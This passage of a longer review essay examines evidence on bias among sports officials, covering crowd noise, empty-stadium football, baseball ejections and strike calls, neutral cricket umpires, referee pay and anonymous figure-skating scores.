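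Other studies found much larger effects. Leitner and Richlan found that home wins fell from 48.1% to 39.8% in their eight leagues, but they could not adjust for team strength because the same rounds in two seasons contain different pairings. *No Home Bias in Ghost Games* (Dilger and Vischer, 2022) reports a fall from 48.2% to 32.5% in Germany's top division, but with only 83 matches without fans.

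Reade and colleagues point out in their review of 21 studies of closed-door football that home advantage had been declining for several years before the pandemic, so part of any difference from older seasons may be due to that trend rather than to empty stadiums. Some results also look more certain than they are. Wunderlich and colleagues criticise one study for counting every match twice, once for each team, which makes the sample appear larger than it is.

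Even without fans, home teams kept a real advantage. Wunderlich and colleagues also looked at 5,624 matches from a very low German amateur division, which almost nobody watches. Home teams there had about the same advantage in points as professional home teams in empty stadiums. Most of home advantage must therefore come from something other than a crowd. A third of a yellow card is small by comparison, because a caution doesn't remove a player from the pitch and decides few matches.

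### The players had lost their crowd too

Visitors may also earn fewer cards in an empty stadium because the home team attacks them less. There is good evidence that home teams attack less without fans. In Wunderlich and colleagues' data, home teams took 2.4 more shots per match than visitors when fans were present, but only 1.0 more when they were absent.

The same thing happens in basketball. *Home is where the hustle is* covers 1,080 games from the 2020/21 season of the NBA, the main American league, 53% of them played in empty arenas because of the pandemic. With a crowd, home teams won 58.65% of games and got more rebounds than the visitors. According to Monash Lens' *It's official* (2023), the researchers concluded that home teams perform better with a crowd.

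The economists Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks tried to rule this explanation out for football by checking six measures of play, including shots, tackles and possession. They found no significant change in any. But their tackling data covered only the top division, which had seven of the 21 closed-door matches. The 95% margin of error was about nine tackles either way, when a team averaged 20, so they could easily have missed a large change in tackling.

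Reade and colleagues looked at yellow cards per foul, which should correct for the amount of foul play. Visitors received one card fewer for every 22 fouls in empty stadiums. This is better evidence, but it comes from 35 closed-door matches. The difference between home and away teams disappeared when they compared a larger set of closed-door matches with all of the roughly 13,000 matches for which they had data on fouls. Foul counts also depend on the referee's own decisions, and they don't measure how serious each foul was, so a clumsy trip counts the same as a dangerous lunge.

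Wunderlich and colleagues found that the home team's lead in shots more than halved in empty stadiums, while its lead in goals barely moved. Steady scores therefore don't convincingly support Bryson and colleagues' argument that the players probably didn't change much. Leitner and Richlan suggest that home players might instead become more aggressive without a crowd behind them. Either kind of change in play could produce part of the swing in cards.

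The players' behavior no longer matters if researchers count mistakes instead of decisions, reviewing the video to judge what the referee should have done. Cohen and colleagues used the verdicts of a German website, where a panel of fans of different clubs votes on disputed goals and penalties. Before video review, referees made 0.19 errors per match against visitors and 0.18 against home teams, counting only errors that affected the score. These errors showed no home bias that an empty stadium could remove, and they remained about even without fans. Earlier studies in Germany had found that referees were less often right when they awarded goals and penalties to home teams, so the question isn't settled even for these calls.

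The NBA office publishes reviews of the calls in the last two minutes of close games. Gong (2022), in *The Effect of the Crowd on Home Bias*, used these reports to compare games in empty arenas in 2020/21 with games from the three seasons or so before the pandemic. The crowd did not cause referees to treat home and away teams differently in those minutes, at least in the regular season. Pelechrinis (2022), who used the same kind of reports along with records of whole games, found a bias towards home teams. The bias was largest in the playoffs, the knockout games that decide the championship, and smaller after the pandemic began. The two results are compatible if basketball crowds influence referees mainly when the stakes are highest, because Gong's finding covers only the regular season.

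### The same tackle, with and without the noise

An experiment can hold the players' behaviour fixed by showing different referees the same incident. In *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) showed 40 qualified referees from an English refereeing club 47 challenges from a Premier League match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. The tape stopped just before the match referee's decision became visible, and the participants had six seconds to choose between a home foul, an away foul, no foul and "uncertain". A randomly chosen 22 of them heard the crowd, and the other 18 watched in silence.

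| Average number of challenges, out of 47 | With crowd noise | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Foul by a home player | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Foul by a visiting player | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| No foul | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The referees who heard the crowd called 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team, but not significantly more against the visitors. The most striking difference, in the last row, is that the noise doubled the number of challenges the referees couldn't decide. Nevill and colleagues treat this as leniency, because on the pitch a referee who is unsure lets play continue. They suggest that the referees were avoiding the stress of an unpopular call. The noise had a similar effect on new referees and on those who had been refereeing for decades.

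The result for home fouls only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. All the incidents also come from one match, so anything peculiar to Liverpool's tackling or its fans affects the whole experiment. The evidence for the increase in uncertainty is much stronger.

Unkelbach and Memmert (2010), in *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions*, combined an analysis of real matches with an experiment on yellow cards. According to the journal's publisher, Human Kinetics (2010), their explanation is that a louder reaction leads referees to judge a foul as more serious. Listening to the crowd is reasonable up to a point, because a bad foul tends to draw a louder roar than a mild one. But most of the crowd supports one team and roars louder when its own player is the victim. In the terms used earlier, the noise is part evidence and part pressure, and a referee who can't separate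 them will favour the home side even without wanting to please it. Players' cries may work in a similar way, since Lex and colleagues (2014) found that they led to more cards.

Spanish match records fit this account fairly well. *How the home crowd affects football referees' decisions* (Jarrett, 2016) describes a study by Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues of 2,651 matches from 2002 to 2010. Referees called equal numbers of fouls against home and visiting teams, but they were more likely to show a card when a visitor committed the foul, especially in front of a large crowd. The researchers suggest that referees blow the whistle almost automatically, then have a moment to hear the crowd before deciding on the punishment. Nevill's referees, whose foul calls did change, had six seconds to think about each one. But nobody measured how serious the Spanish fouls were, so visitors may have committed worse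 ones.

These experiments show that noise can change a referee's judgement when the players' conduct stays the same, but not how much of the swing in real matches came from noise. A referee watching a screen has no angry players around him and no assessor in the stands, and his career doesn't depend on his answer. He also lacks the view from the pitch, which might make him rely on the sound more than he normally would. The experiments could therefore understate or exaggerate the effect of a real crowd.

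### Why would cards change and not added time?

Part of the contrast may come from imprecise measurement. Békés and colleagues' estimate for added time is consistent with a sizeable fall, and Kocsoy did find one. Dilger and Vischer also report less added time in German closed-door matches. But only about 30 of their 83 matches would have had a one-goal margin, and a gap measured on so few would have a standard error of around 25 seconds. Larger samples of one-goal matches from the closures would do more to explain the contrast than any new theory.

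If the contrast is real, changes in how the teams played may explain some of it. Researchers can adjust added time for logged stoppages, but they have no comparable record of how dangerous each tackle was. A change in play would therefore show up in the card figures and largely drop out of the added-time figures. Researchers have tested this explanation only with the rough measures of play described above, but the experiments make it unlikely that changes in play account for everything.

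Crowd noise may also be more useful to a referee when he judges a tackle than when he decides on added time. A roar comes immediately after a tackle and seems to be evidence about it. But the referee can't learn from the noise how many seconds a substitution took, and he decides on added time over several minutes. The experiments support the part of this idea about tackles. Neither asked referees to decide on added time, which would be simple to test.

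Cohen and colleagues argue instead that referees resist the crowd when television can prove them wrong, as with a goal or a penalty, and give way when the decision is a matter of opinion, as with a yellow card. They found that after a clear mistake against the home team, referees showed the visitors more yellow cards, as if to make up for it, but didn't do this in empty stadiums. Before video review, referees didn't compensate the visitors in this way for mistakes against them.

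This can't easily explain the added-time results. If referees added time fairly because viewers could check it with a stopwatch, there should have been no home bias in full stadiums, but there was. If added time is instead a matter of opinion, the bias should have faded when the crowd was gone, as it did for cards.

If Békés and colleagues are right that the host club is behind the bias in added time, the two biases have different sources. The club's players and manager were still at the ground during the closures, so their influence could have continued. No study of the closures has tested this directly. In earlier work, Leitner and Richlan counted 19.5% fewer heated exchanges among players, staff and officials in matches without fans. If arguments on the pitch were the source of the bias in added time, that bias should have weakened a little too, but a fifth of 13 seconds is less than three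 seconds, and no study so far could have detected so small a change.

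## Does arguing with the official pay?

Football researchers have no record of what players and managers say to the referee. In baseball, the umpire ejects people from the game for the worst arguments, and the game records give the reason for each ejection. Cameras in every Major League stadium also track the ball, so researchers can check the umpire's calls before and after the argument.

When the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike or a ball. It is a strike if it touches the strike zone, an area as wide as the plate that reaches from just below the batter's knees to the middle of his chest. Otherwise it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out and four balls let him walk to first base, so a strike hurts the team at bat.

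Guérette (2025), in *L'influence des forces sociales sur la prise de décision des arbitres sportifs*, tested whether abusing an umpire changes his later calls. The study, which he first published with Caroline Blais and Daniel Fiset in *Psychological Science*, covers 1,204 ejections in 1,001 games from 2010 to 2019. Umpires ruled on 153,255 pitches in those games, about four-fifths of them in games where the dispute was about the strike zone.

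The researchers used 3.4 million pitches from games without ejections to estimate how likely umpires are to call a strike, given the pitch's location and type, the season, the count of balls and strikes, and whether the pitcher and batter were left- or right-handed. They then looked at how umpires departed from that norm in games with ejections. Their model also accounts for which team was at home and for the habits of the individual umpire, catcher, batter and pitcher.

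Before an ejection over the strike zone, the odds of a called strike were 48% higher for the complaining team's batters than for their opponents on comparable pitches. Afterwards, the complaining team's odds fell by 30% and the opponents' odds rose by 23%. That left the complaining team's odds 16% lower than the opponents', with a 95% interval from 7% to 24%. The table applies these figures to a pitch that, before the ejection, umpires would call a strike half the time against an opposing batter.

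| Chance of a called strike | Before the ejection | After the ejection |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining team's batter | 60% | 51% |
| Opposing batter | 50% | 55% |

Guérette concludes that umpires move towards the aggressor's view to avoid more abuse. He also considered whether they were compensating the team for losing one of its members. If so, a team should get more favourable calls after losing a star than a fringe player, and after losing a player than a coach. But the ejected player's experience, performance and All-Star selections (for the annual game between the league's best players) made no detectable difference, and calls shifted more after coaches were ejected than after players were. The Institute for Replication, which checks published research, reproduced the main result and found that it held up under other statistical specifications, but those checks don't establish why the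 calls changed.

### Correction, luck or giving way

*Getting Ejected Works*, a post on the community pages of the baseball site FanGraphs, found the same pattern in 308 games and about 47,000 pitches, some of which probably overlap with Guérette's. The complaining team had been facing a larger strike zone, and after the ejection umpires slightly overcorrected. The post suggests two possible reasons. Ejection is a heavy penalty, so the umpire may take a person's willingness to risk it as a sign that the complaint is serious, or he may dislike being yelled at in front of thousands of people.

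A commenter on the post raised a third possibility, regression to the mean. Umpires make random errors, and players are more likely to lose their temper on days when the errors have gone against them. Calls during the rest of the game will usually be less unfavorable, whether or not anyone loses their temper.

In Guérette's data, umpires had ruled on about 48 pitches to each team by the time of the ejection in an average game, and the complaining team was about half a call worse off than its opponents. Random errors at the observed rate would make that gap vary by two or three calls from one game to the next. If teams were slightly more likely to lose their temper on unlucky days, that could therefore explain the whole average disadvantage.

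The shift may have happened because the complaining team's luck changed, because the umpire learned from the argument that he was being too harsh, or because he gave way to avoid another scene. Luck and accurate correction should only bring the two teams level, while an umpire who gives way may put the complaining team ahead. Cameras show where each pitch went, so Guérette could count both the strikes wrongly called on pitches outside the zone and the strikes missed on pitches inside it.

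| Share of called pitches | Strike wrongly called | Strike missed | Net errors against the batter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaining team, before | 3.72% | 3.05% | +0.67 |
| Opponents, before | 2.99% | 3.47% | −0.48 |
| Complaining team, after | 3.13% | 3.40% | −0.27 |
| Opponents, after | 3.23% | 3.15% | +0.08 |

Before the ejection, the complaining team was worse off by 1.1 calls per 100 pitches, well outside the margin of error. Afterwards it was better off by 0.35 calls, but the margin of error is about half a call either way, so these counts can't show that umpires overcorrected. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either. It rose only from 93.2% to 93.5% for the complaining team's batters, but even a good correction might raise it little more than that, because an umpire who slightly misplaces the edge of the strike zone mostly swaps one kind of mistake for the other.

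Guérette's statistical model is more sensitive because it compares pitches in similar places, and it does show an overshoot. On the scale the model uses, about two-thirds of the shift brought the teams level and the other third put the complaining team ahead. But the model doesn't account for how an umpire's treatment of a team may vary from game to game, so its margin of error is probably too narrow.

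Even a real overshoot wouldn't prove that umpires gave in to abuse, because an umpire who realises he has wronged a team may try to make up for it without being afraid of anyone. Under baseball's official rules, umpires must never "even up" after a mistake, which suggests that some are tempted to. Cohen and colleagues found signs that German football referees also do this, though only when a crowd is present.

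The FanGraphs reader also proposed a way to measure the effect of luck. Researchers would find games without an ejection in which one team had been treated just as badly over the first four innings, and see how the calls changed over the last five. Any additional shift in the games with an ejection could then be attributed to the argument. This would also account for umpires who even up their calls unprompted, but it wouldn't show whether umpires were correcting their mistakes or giving in to pressure.

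To test whether umpires give way to pressure, researchers need groundless complaints. If the cameras show that the earlier calls were fair, or even favoured the complaining team, the umpire has nothing to correct and the team has no run of bad luck that would end on its own. A shift in the team's favour would then suggest that the umpire gave way. Guérette didn't analyse these games separately, and he proposes laboratory experiments on the question instead. He told Dolan (2024), in *Scientists find verbal abuse influences umpire decisions in Major League Baseball*, that shouting at a perfectly impartial umpire might have completely different results.

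The subject of the dispute mattered too. When umpires ejected someone for abuse over another kind of decision, or for aggression towards an opponent, their ball and strike calls did not clearly change. Guérette infers that criticism affects only the kind of decision it targets. This counts against the idea that a browbeaten umpire favours the abuser in everything. But umpires hadn't clearly favoured either team before those ejections, so explanations based on luck or correction also predict no shift.

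Those games provide only about 30,000 pitches, so the estimates are also imprecise. After someone was aggressive towards an opponent, the other team's odds of a called strike rose by 23%, the same increase as in strike-zone disputes, but the interval runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 66%.

The difference between coaches and players has a similar explanation. Before a coach's ejection, his team's odds of a called strike were 67% higher than the opponents', compared with 37% higher before a player's. We would expect a larger shift after a coach's ejection if there was more bad luck to wear off or more bias to correct.

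Whatever the cause, the gain is tiny. After an average ejection, umpires ruled on about 29 pitches to each team in the rest of the game. Even if the argument caused the entire shift, it would amount to less than half a call per game, and the overshoot alone comes to about one call in ten games. Another FanGraphs reader suggested that teams plan ejections and choose yesterday's starting pitcher because they would miss him least, but on these figures the benefit would hardly justify the effort.

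### The arguments officials put up with

Ejections capture only extreme arguments. The league's umpire manual lists personal insults, profanity aimed at the umpire, and refusing to stop after a warning as grounds for ejection. Several umpires quoted in Guérette's thesis explain that a player may swear about a call but not at the person who made it. The team had probably been complaining for some time before the ejection, so the "before" period isn't free of pressure. An umpire who tolerates abuse without ejecting anyone never appears in the data, although he may be the most likely to give in to pressure.

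Football referees say they tolerate a good deal from players. In *May I Curse a Referee?*, Praschinger, Pomikal and Stieger (2011) asked 113 Austrian referees to imagine that a captain demands a penalty, hears why he isn't getting one, and insults the referee as he walks away. The questionnaire listed 28 possible insults, and football's laws at the time prescribed a red card, which sends the player off, for each.

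| Referee's response | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Red card | 55.7% |
| Yellow card, or a ten-minute suspension in youth games | 25.2% |
| Verbal warning | 12.1% |
| Nothing | 7.0% |

Only 11 of the referees would have shown a red card for all 28 insults. Sexual insults drew more red cards than remarks about the referee's appearance, but the referees' experience and the level at which they refereed made no difference. Praschinger and colleagues suggest that referees see themselves as managers of a game and weigh enforcing the rules strictly against keeping the match under control.

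These are answers to a questionnaire, and some participants may have treated it as a test of the rules, which would make them look stricter than they are. The study didn't test whether an insult affects the next decision, so it can't show that swearing at a referee works. It suggests that referees punish swearing less than the laws require, so even a small chance of influencing the referee could make it worthwhile.

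Coaches may also influence officials without abusing them. In a judo study by Souchon and colleagues (2013), described in Guérette's literature review, a coach's shout during an ambiguous throw tended to move the referee's verdict in favour of the coach's athlete. Debanne (2014) suggests that handball coaches are more likely to influence later decisions if they show superior technical knowledge when criticising a call, though he acknowledges that his exploratory study needs confirmation. A coach who knows the rules better than the referee may also be right, in which case the referee has good reason to listen.

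### Why a cry brings a card but not a foul

A player who screams when tackled is also appealing to the referee. In *Influence of players' vocalisations on soccer referees' decisions* (Lex, Pizzera and colleagues, 2014), 50 female referees at a German Football Association workshop watched clips of 52 disputed tackles from men's fourth-division matches. The fouled player's cry was clearly audible in every clip. Two groups of referees watched the same clips in the same order, but each clip played with sound for one group and silently for the other. After each clip, the referees decided whether the tackle was a foul and, if so, whether it deserved a card.

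The cries made no detectable difference to how often the referees called a foul, which was 62.5% of the time overall. But when they called a foul, they gave a yellow card 30.8% of the time with sound and 23.6% without.

The cries probably affected cards but not foul decisions because a cry seems to be better evidence of how much a tackle hurt than of whether it was a foul. Lex and colleagues suggest that referees learn from experience that players often cry out theatrically after mild contact, and so ignore the noise when deciding whether there was a foul. The camera also had a clear view of the tackle, so referees could see much of what they needed for that decision. How much the tackle hurt is harder to see, and a scream seems to show it directly. The foul decisions were not simply too clear for a cry to affect, since the researchers had picked questionable tackles and the referees disagreed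 about many of them. Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues' Spanish match records show a similar split, with the home crowd affecting cards but not fouls.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A player who exaggerates to win a free kick has just as much reason to exaggerate to get an opponent booked, so a referee who distrusts the cry in the first case should distrust it in the second. Lex and colleagues suggest that the sound of pain arouses empathy, which then affects how the referee sees the tackle, but they call this speculation. The cries may also have had a small effect on foul decisions. With about 1,300 judgements in each condition, a change of three or four percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

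We also can't say whether the extra cards were mistakes, because the researchers did not establish the correct decisions. The match referees had given a foul in all 52 cases and shown no cards, but if players scream louder when a tackle is worse, some of the extra cards may have been deserved. The silent clips also lacked every other sound of the match, so the cry may not have caused the whole difference.

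Lex and colleagues estimate that up to 15 foul decisions per match could be affected. This estimate seems to count every yellow card the referees would give, including those they would have given without hearing a player cry out. A match has about 50 foul decisions, so an increase of 7.2 percentage points comes to fewer than four extra cards. Even that assumes that every foul is as debatable as those in the clips and that every fouled player cries out.

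### Stars who say nothing

Some players get favourable calls without complaining. In *Seeing Stars* (2014), Kim and King compared baseball umpires' calls with the tracked location of each pitch. Their sample was nearly 800,000 pitches from about 5,000 games in 2008 and 2009, according to Columbia Business School's *All Star Pitchers Will Hate Instant Replay*. Umpires gave All-Star pitchers a larger strike zone and were less likely to call their true strikes balls.

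Greenemeier reports in *Umpires Show Bias for Stars and Strikes* that umpires got about 14% of the calls wrong and were least accurate in the ninth inning with the game at stake. Umpires most favoured stars known for good control, that is, for usually putting the ball where they want it.

That last detail suggests that umpires may be making an inference rather than doing the pitcher a favour. A pitcher with good control hits the zone more often, so an umpire who couldn't quite see where the ball went has some reason to guess that it was a strike. In the model from the opening section, reputation would then change the umpire's estimate of $e$ and add nothing to $p$. This is still unfair to the batter, who is entitled to a ruling based on this pitch alone. In Columbia Business School's *Eyeballing Experts*, Kim says the bias may come from unconscious expectations, in which case an umpire could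 favour stars without wishing to please them.

The stars' advantage may have shrunk since then. *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* notes that umpires became steadily more accurate between 2008 and 2023, a period in which the league began to monitor their calls and give them feedback. A rule against arguing would do little to reduce the advantage, because the umpire already knows who is pitching. Such a rule may also do little about the extra seconds that football referees give to strong clubs. In Guérette's data, calls shifted no more after a star's outburst than after anyone else's, so the stars' advantage doesn't seem to come from arguing.

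## Does it help to appoint, place and pay officials independently?

A ban on arguing would not change an official's nationality, employer or closeness to the crowd. Some sports have also introduced separations, which are arrangements that stop the judged party from choosing, rewarding, reaching or addressing the overseer. Cricket stopped using umpires from the home country, England put its top football referees on a salary, and figure skating hid which judge gave which score. Some German football grounds also happen to have a running track between the crowd and the pitch. In all four cases, the officials at the event still make the decision.

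### Neutral umpires in cricket

In cricket, a bowler tries to hit a set of upright stumps, called the wicket, which a batter from the other team defends. The leg before wicket (LBW) rule is meant to stop batters from blocking the ball with their legs. If the ball hits the batter anywhere other than on the bat or gloves, the bowling team can appeal. The umpire then gives the batter out if he thinks the ball would have hit the stumps, subject to conditions about where it bounced and where it struck the batter. He has to predict the path of a ball that may have been bowled only half a second earlier, so he has plenty of room to favour one side.

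In Tests, the most important international cricket matches, each team has up to two turns to bat, called innings. Until 1994, both umpires in a Test came from the home country. The International Cricket Council, which governs the sport, then required one neutral umpire, from neither team's country, and from 2002 it required two. *Home bias in officiating* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2015) compared LBW decisions in 1,000 Tests from 1986 to 2012. The last column of the table allows for the strength of both teams, the host country, the length of the innings and other differences.

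| Umpires | Tests | LBWs per innings, home team | LBWs per innings, visitors | Adjusted difference for home team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two home | 206 | 1.32 | 1.57 | −0.28 |
| One home, one neutral | 348 | 1.28 | 1.42 | −0.13 |
| Two neutral | 446 | 1.46 | 1.47 | −0.08 |

With two home umpires, home teams suffered almost a fifth fewer LBWs than visitors, but with two neutral umpires the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Home players might also get out LBW less often because they know the local pitches, but that advantage should be about the same whoever is umpiring, so it is unlikely to explain why the gap shrank as neutral umpires came in. Sacheti and colleagues describe the effect of two home umpires as roughly one extra decision in the home team's favour in every innings, but their own estimate of 0.28 works out to about one every two matches.

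The evidence is less decisive than the pattern suggests. On the published figures, the fall between two home umpires and two neutral ones is about 1.7 times its standard error, which passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The new neutral umpires under the 2002 rule change also came from an Elite Panel that promoted good performers and dropped bad ones. Three of the original eight lost their contracts in 2004. Around the same time, broadcasters began to show computer reconstructions of the ball's path. Umpires might therefore have become fairer because they were better and more closely watched, whatever their nationality. However, about three-quarters of the estimated fall came with the single neutral umpire, which was introduced before the panel existed.

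That single neutral umpire may have changed his colleague's behaviour too. The two umpires take turns at the end where LBW decisions arise, and Sacheti and colleagues couldn't tell which of them had made each one, as The Conversation's *It's just not cricket* notes. If the home umpire had carried on as before, we would expect a gap of about 0.18, halfway between the gaps for two home and two neutral umpires. The actual gap was 0.13, a difference well within the margin of error. However, Fernando and George (2024), in *Peer pressure and discrimination*, found direct evidence that home umpires were less biased when they worked beside a neutral colleague, though only temporarily. Performance evaluation by monitors the umpires couldn't see made no difference. According to The Hindu's *Does the presence of neutral umpires mitigate bias in cricket?*, the data cover nearly 110,000 decisions in 3,891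 matches. Pairs that included a neutral umpire gave 14% more discretionary decisions against the home team and 23% fewer against the visitors.

Home umpires could have favoured their own country because they wanted it to win or because a home crowd sways umpires from its own country more easily. Test crowds are usually larger early in the match, so Sacheti and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing early and late innings. With two home umpires, the bias was clear in the last two innings but much smaller, and not statistically significant, in the first two. They conclude that the umpires' own preference mattered more than the crowd. But late decisions affect the result more directly, which could make a smaller crowd more insistent, and the difference between the early and late estimates could be due to chance.

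Two earlier studies found no benefit from neutrality. Ringrose (2006) found that home teams suffered fewer LBWs, but found no significant evidence that neutral umpires reduced the gap. He measured LBWs as a share of all dismissals. Sacheti and colleagues argue that this hides some of the bias, because an umpire who refuses to give a batter out LBW also lowers the total number of dismissals. When they used a similar measure, the bias was no longer significant even with two home umpires. Buraimo and colleagues (2012) found that home bias persisted in football's Champions League, where the referee is always neutral. A neutral referee has no national loyalty to either team, but he still works at the home club's ground in front of a home crowd. Referees in domestic football leagues generally have no national stake in the result either, and they still give losing home teams extra stoppage time.

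### When the home umpires came back

To reduce travel during the pandemic, the International Cricket Council allowed home umpires again from the summer of 2020. *Can awareness reduce (and reverse) identity-driven bias in judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) compared 63 Tests from this period with 90 played under neutral umpires in the previous two and a half years. Home teams did worse with home umpires, although biased umpires should have helped them. Home batters had suffered 26% fewer LBWs than visitors under neutral umpires, after adjustments, but this gap was no longer distinguishable from zero under home umpires. Home teams also won 44% of matches, down from 59%.

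Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the umpires knew about the old bias, expected people to look for it, and overcompensated. In their model, an umpire can favour the home team, $H$, or the visitors, $A$. Either decision gives him some satisfaction $u$ and costs him some reputation $c$, and both are larger when he favours his own country. He favours the home team when

$$\frac{w_u(u_H-u_A)}{c_H-c_A} > w_c, \qquad w_c=\frac{(c_H+c_A)/2}{c_H-c_A},$$

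where $w_u$ and $w_c$ are the weights he puts on satisfaction and reputation. Scrutiny adds the same amount $\Delta$ to both costs. In an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits this would change nothing, because the difference between the two costs stays the same. But here it raises $w_c$ by $\Delta/(c_H-c_A)$.

Suppose the costs are 2 and 1, the difference in satisfaction is 2, and $w_u$ is 1. The left-hand side is then 2 and $w_c$ is 1.5, so the umpire favours the home team. If scrutiny adds 1 to each cost, $w_c$ rises to 2.5 and he favours the visitors. The reversal depends on the assumption that people care disproportionately about reputation when all the options are costly. The economists didn't test that assumption separately.

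Simpler explanations could account for part of the change. To make up for the home umpires' lack of experience, the council allowed each team three failed challenges per innings instead of two, so reviews may have corrected more of the umpires' mistakes. The estimated shift is significant only at the 10% level, and when Chowdhury and colleagues adjust for the number of reviews, it halves and is no longer statistically significant. Some matches also had no crowd, although the drop in the home team's advantage was no clearer in those matches.

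The 26% gap arose under neutral umpires, yet it is larger than the gap that Sacheti and colleagues found with two *home* umpires in earlier decades. This may be because the two studies adjust for different things, or because home batters have become better at avoiding LBWs on their own pitches. Either way, the gap in LBWs can change a good deal without any change in who appoints the umpires. This weakens both studies somewhat, because each attributes a change in the gap to the umpires' nationality or to how they responded to it.

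The home umpires' conduct in the pandemic Tests suggests that scrutiny can sometimes substitute for neutral appointment. All of these Tests were televised, and the umpires knew why cricket had stopped using home umpires, so the matches don't show that neutral umpires were never needed. Fernando and George's finding about unseen monitors suggests that scrutiny works only when officials feel watched.

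### A running track between the crowd and the referee

If noise and hostility sway a referee, a running track that keeps spectators further from the pitch should help. Dohmen (2005), in *Social Pressure Influences Decisions of Individuals*, tested this with 3,519 matches in Germany's top division from 1992 to 2003. He estimated that in grounds without a track, referees added almost a minute more stoppage time when the home team was a goal behind than when it was a goal ahead. In grounds with a track, the estimated difference was about ten seconds and could have been due to chance.

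Dohmen's equations allow the bias to change with the size of the crowd and with how full the ground is, and the estimates of a minute and of ten seconds are what they predict for an empty ground. For a crowd of 30,000 that fills 70% of the ground, the same equations predict a bias of about 28 seconds without a track and 27 seconds with one. Dohmen notes in a footnote that the difference between the two kinds of ground disappears when he stops letting the bias vary with the crowd. His data therefore give little reason to think that a track reduces bias in added time.

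The evidence is better for goals and penalties. Specialists from a sports data company watched recordings of these decisions and classified each one as correct, disputable or wrong. Penalty awards were 10% less likely to be correct in grounds without a running track. Referees also awarded more penalties in those grounds, 0.28 per match compared with 0.25 in grounds with a track, and more of the goals they allowed were mistakes.

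But referees can be less accurate without being more biased. Dohmen found no evidence that the difference in the refereeing of goals significantly benefited home teams. A nearby crowd may mostly distract or confuse the referee, much as crowd noise made the referees in Nevill's experiment less certain. Dohmen's wording later moved toward this explanation. The working paper presents the crowd's closeness as determining how strongly it influences referees, while the abstract of the published article, *The influence of social forces* (2008), links closeness only to "the quality of refereeing".

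Békés and colleagues object that no top German club has a running track. This is fair for the 2010s but doesn't fit Dohmen's matches so well, because Bayern Munich, the country's biggest club, still had a track in 2005, according to the University of Bonn's *Pressure on football referees is greater if there's no running track* (2005). If referees favour big clubs, Bayern's matches would have made the grounds with tracks look *more* biased and could have hidden a real benefit of keeping the crowd further from the pitch.

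We therefore can't say which way the differences between clubs distort the comparison. A better test would follow clubs that move to a new ground or remove their track, and compare their matches before and after the change with those of clubs whose grounds stayed the same.

### Paying referees a salary

Before the 2001/02 season, referees in England's Premier League were amateurs who earned as little as a few hundred pounds a match. The league then gave its referees a retainer of £33,000 a year plus £900 a match. A referee with a good salary has more to lose if his employer catches him favouring a team, so he should be more willing to upset the home side. Higher pay has this effect only if the employer checks for bias and wants to get rid of it.

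Rickman and Witt (2005), in *Favouritism and financial incentives*, compared added time in 1999/2000 and 2002/03. They skipped the seasons just before and after the new contracts began, when referees might have been anticipating the change or still adjusting to it. In 311 matches with a one-goal margin, referees in the earlier season added about 30 seconds more when the home team was behind than when it was ahead. (The 32 seconds listed for England in the table of leagues matches this estimate for 1999/2000, not an average of the two seasons.) By 2002/03 the gap had fallen to about 5 seconds. The fall remained when they compared each referee with himself, so better hiring alone doesn't explain it.

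English football as a whole might have been getting fairer, so Rickman and Witt compared the Premier League with the First Division, the level below, where referees were still amateurs. Relative to that division, the Premier League's bias fell by 35 to 38 seconds. The Premier League's own gap fell by about 24 seconds, and about 14 seconds of the relative fall came from the First Division, where the estimated gap grew from about 6 seconds to 20. Nobody has explained why the bias would have grown there, and chance is a likely answer. Most estimates of the new contracts' effect are significant only at the 10% level.

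The larger difficulty is that the money came with much closer supervision. Referees now met every two weeks to discuss their decisions and received more training, and assessors watched them from the stands. Those who did badly could lose match assignments or their place on the list, and one referee was banned for 28 days in 2004 for wrongly punishing a player. Rickman and Witt call their result a financial incentive effect, but they cannot separate the effect of the pay from that of the supervision. Team managers also now sent in reports on referees, so part of the supervision gave the judged parties a new way to put pressure on them.

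In Germany, referees' match fees rose from 2,500 marks in 1992 to 6,000 in 2000, without a switch to salaries. Dohmen's estimates for individual seasons show no steady fall in bias over those years. The gap was 43 seconds in 1994/95, slightly reversed in 1995/96, and 25 seconds in 2000/01. These estimates are noisy, but they don't support the idea that higher pay alone makes referees fairer. Official observers already attended German matches and graded referees on whether they had the courage to make unpopular decisions.

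In VoxEU's *Upping their game*, Bryson, Buraimo and Simmons conclude that salaries improved English referees' performance and that the improvement didn't depend on who joined or left the profession. But performance is a broader measure than home bias. Békés and colleagues still found a home bias of 9 seconds in England in the 2010s, so the salaried contracts either didn't eliminate the bias or eliminated it only temporarily.

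### Hiding which judge gave which score

In figure skating, a panel of judges from different countries scores each performance. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in return for a Russian vote for a French couple in another event. She later retracted this. The International Skating Union, which runs the sport, responded by no longer publishing which judge gave which score. It hoped this would make such bargains unenforceable, because the people pressing a judge could not check whether she had voted as promised.

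Secrecy also makes it harder to measure an individual judge's bias. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, got around this by asking whether skaters score higher when someone from their own country is on the panel. His equation is

$$s_{crp} = b\,J_{cr} + a_c + n_r + e_{crp}.$$

Here $s_{crp}$ is the score that skater $c$ receives for performance $p$ in round $r$, and $J_{cr}$ is 1 if the panel for that round includes a judge from the skater's country and 0 otherwise. The term $a_c$ is the skater's usual standard, $n_r$ is how generous the panel was in that round, and $e_{crp}$ is everything else. The coefficient $b$ is the advantage of having a compatriot judge. It includes the judge's own favouritism and any votes he or she has obtained from the others.

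This advantage was about 20% larger after the scores became anonymous. The increase wasn't statistically significant and could be chance, but there is no sign of the fall the reform was meant to produce. The average panel had also grown from about eight judges to eleven, which should have reduced each judge's influence. The Skating Union later brought in a new scoring system that relied less on the judges' opinions, and the advantage rose slightly again.

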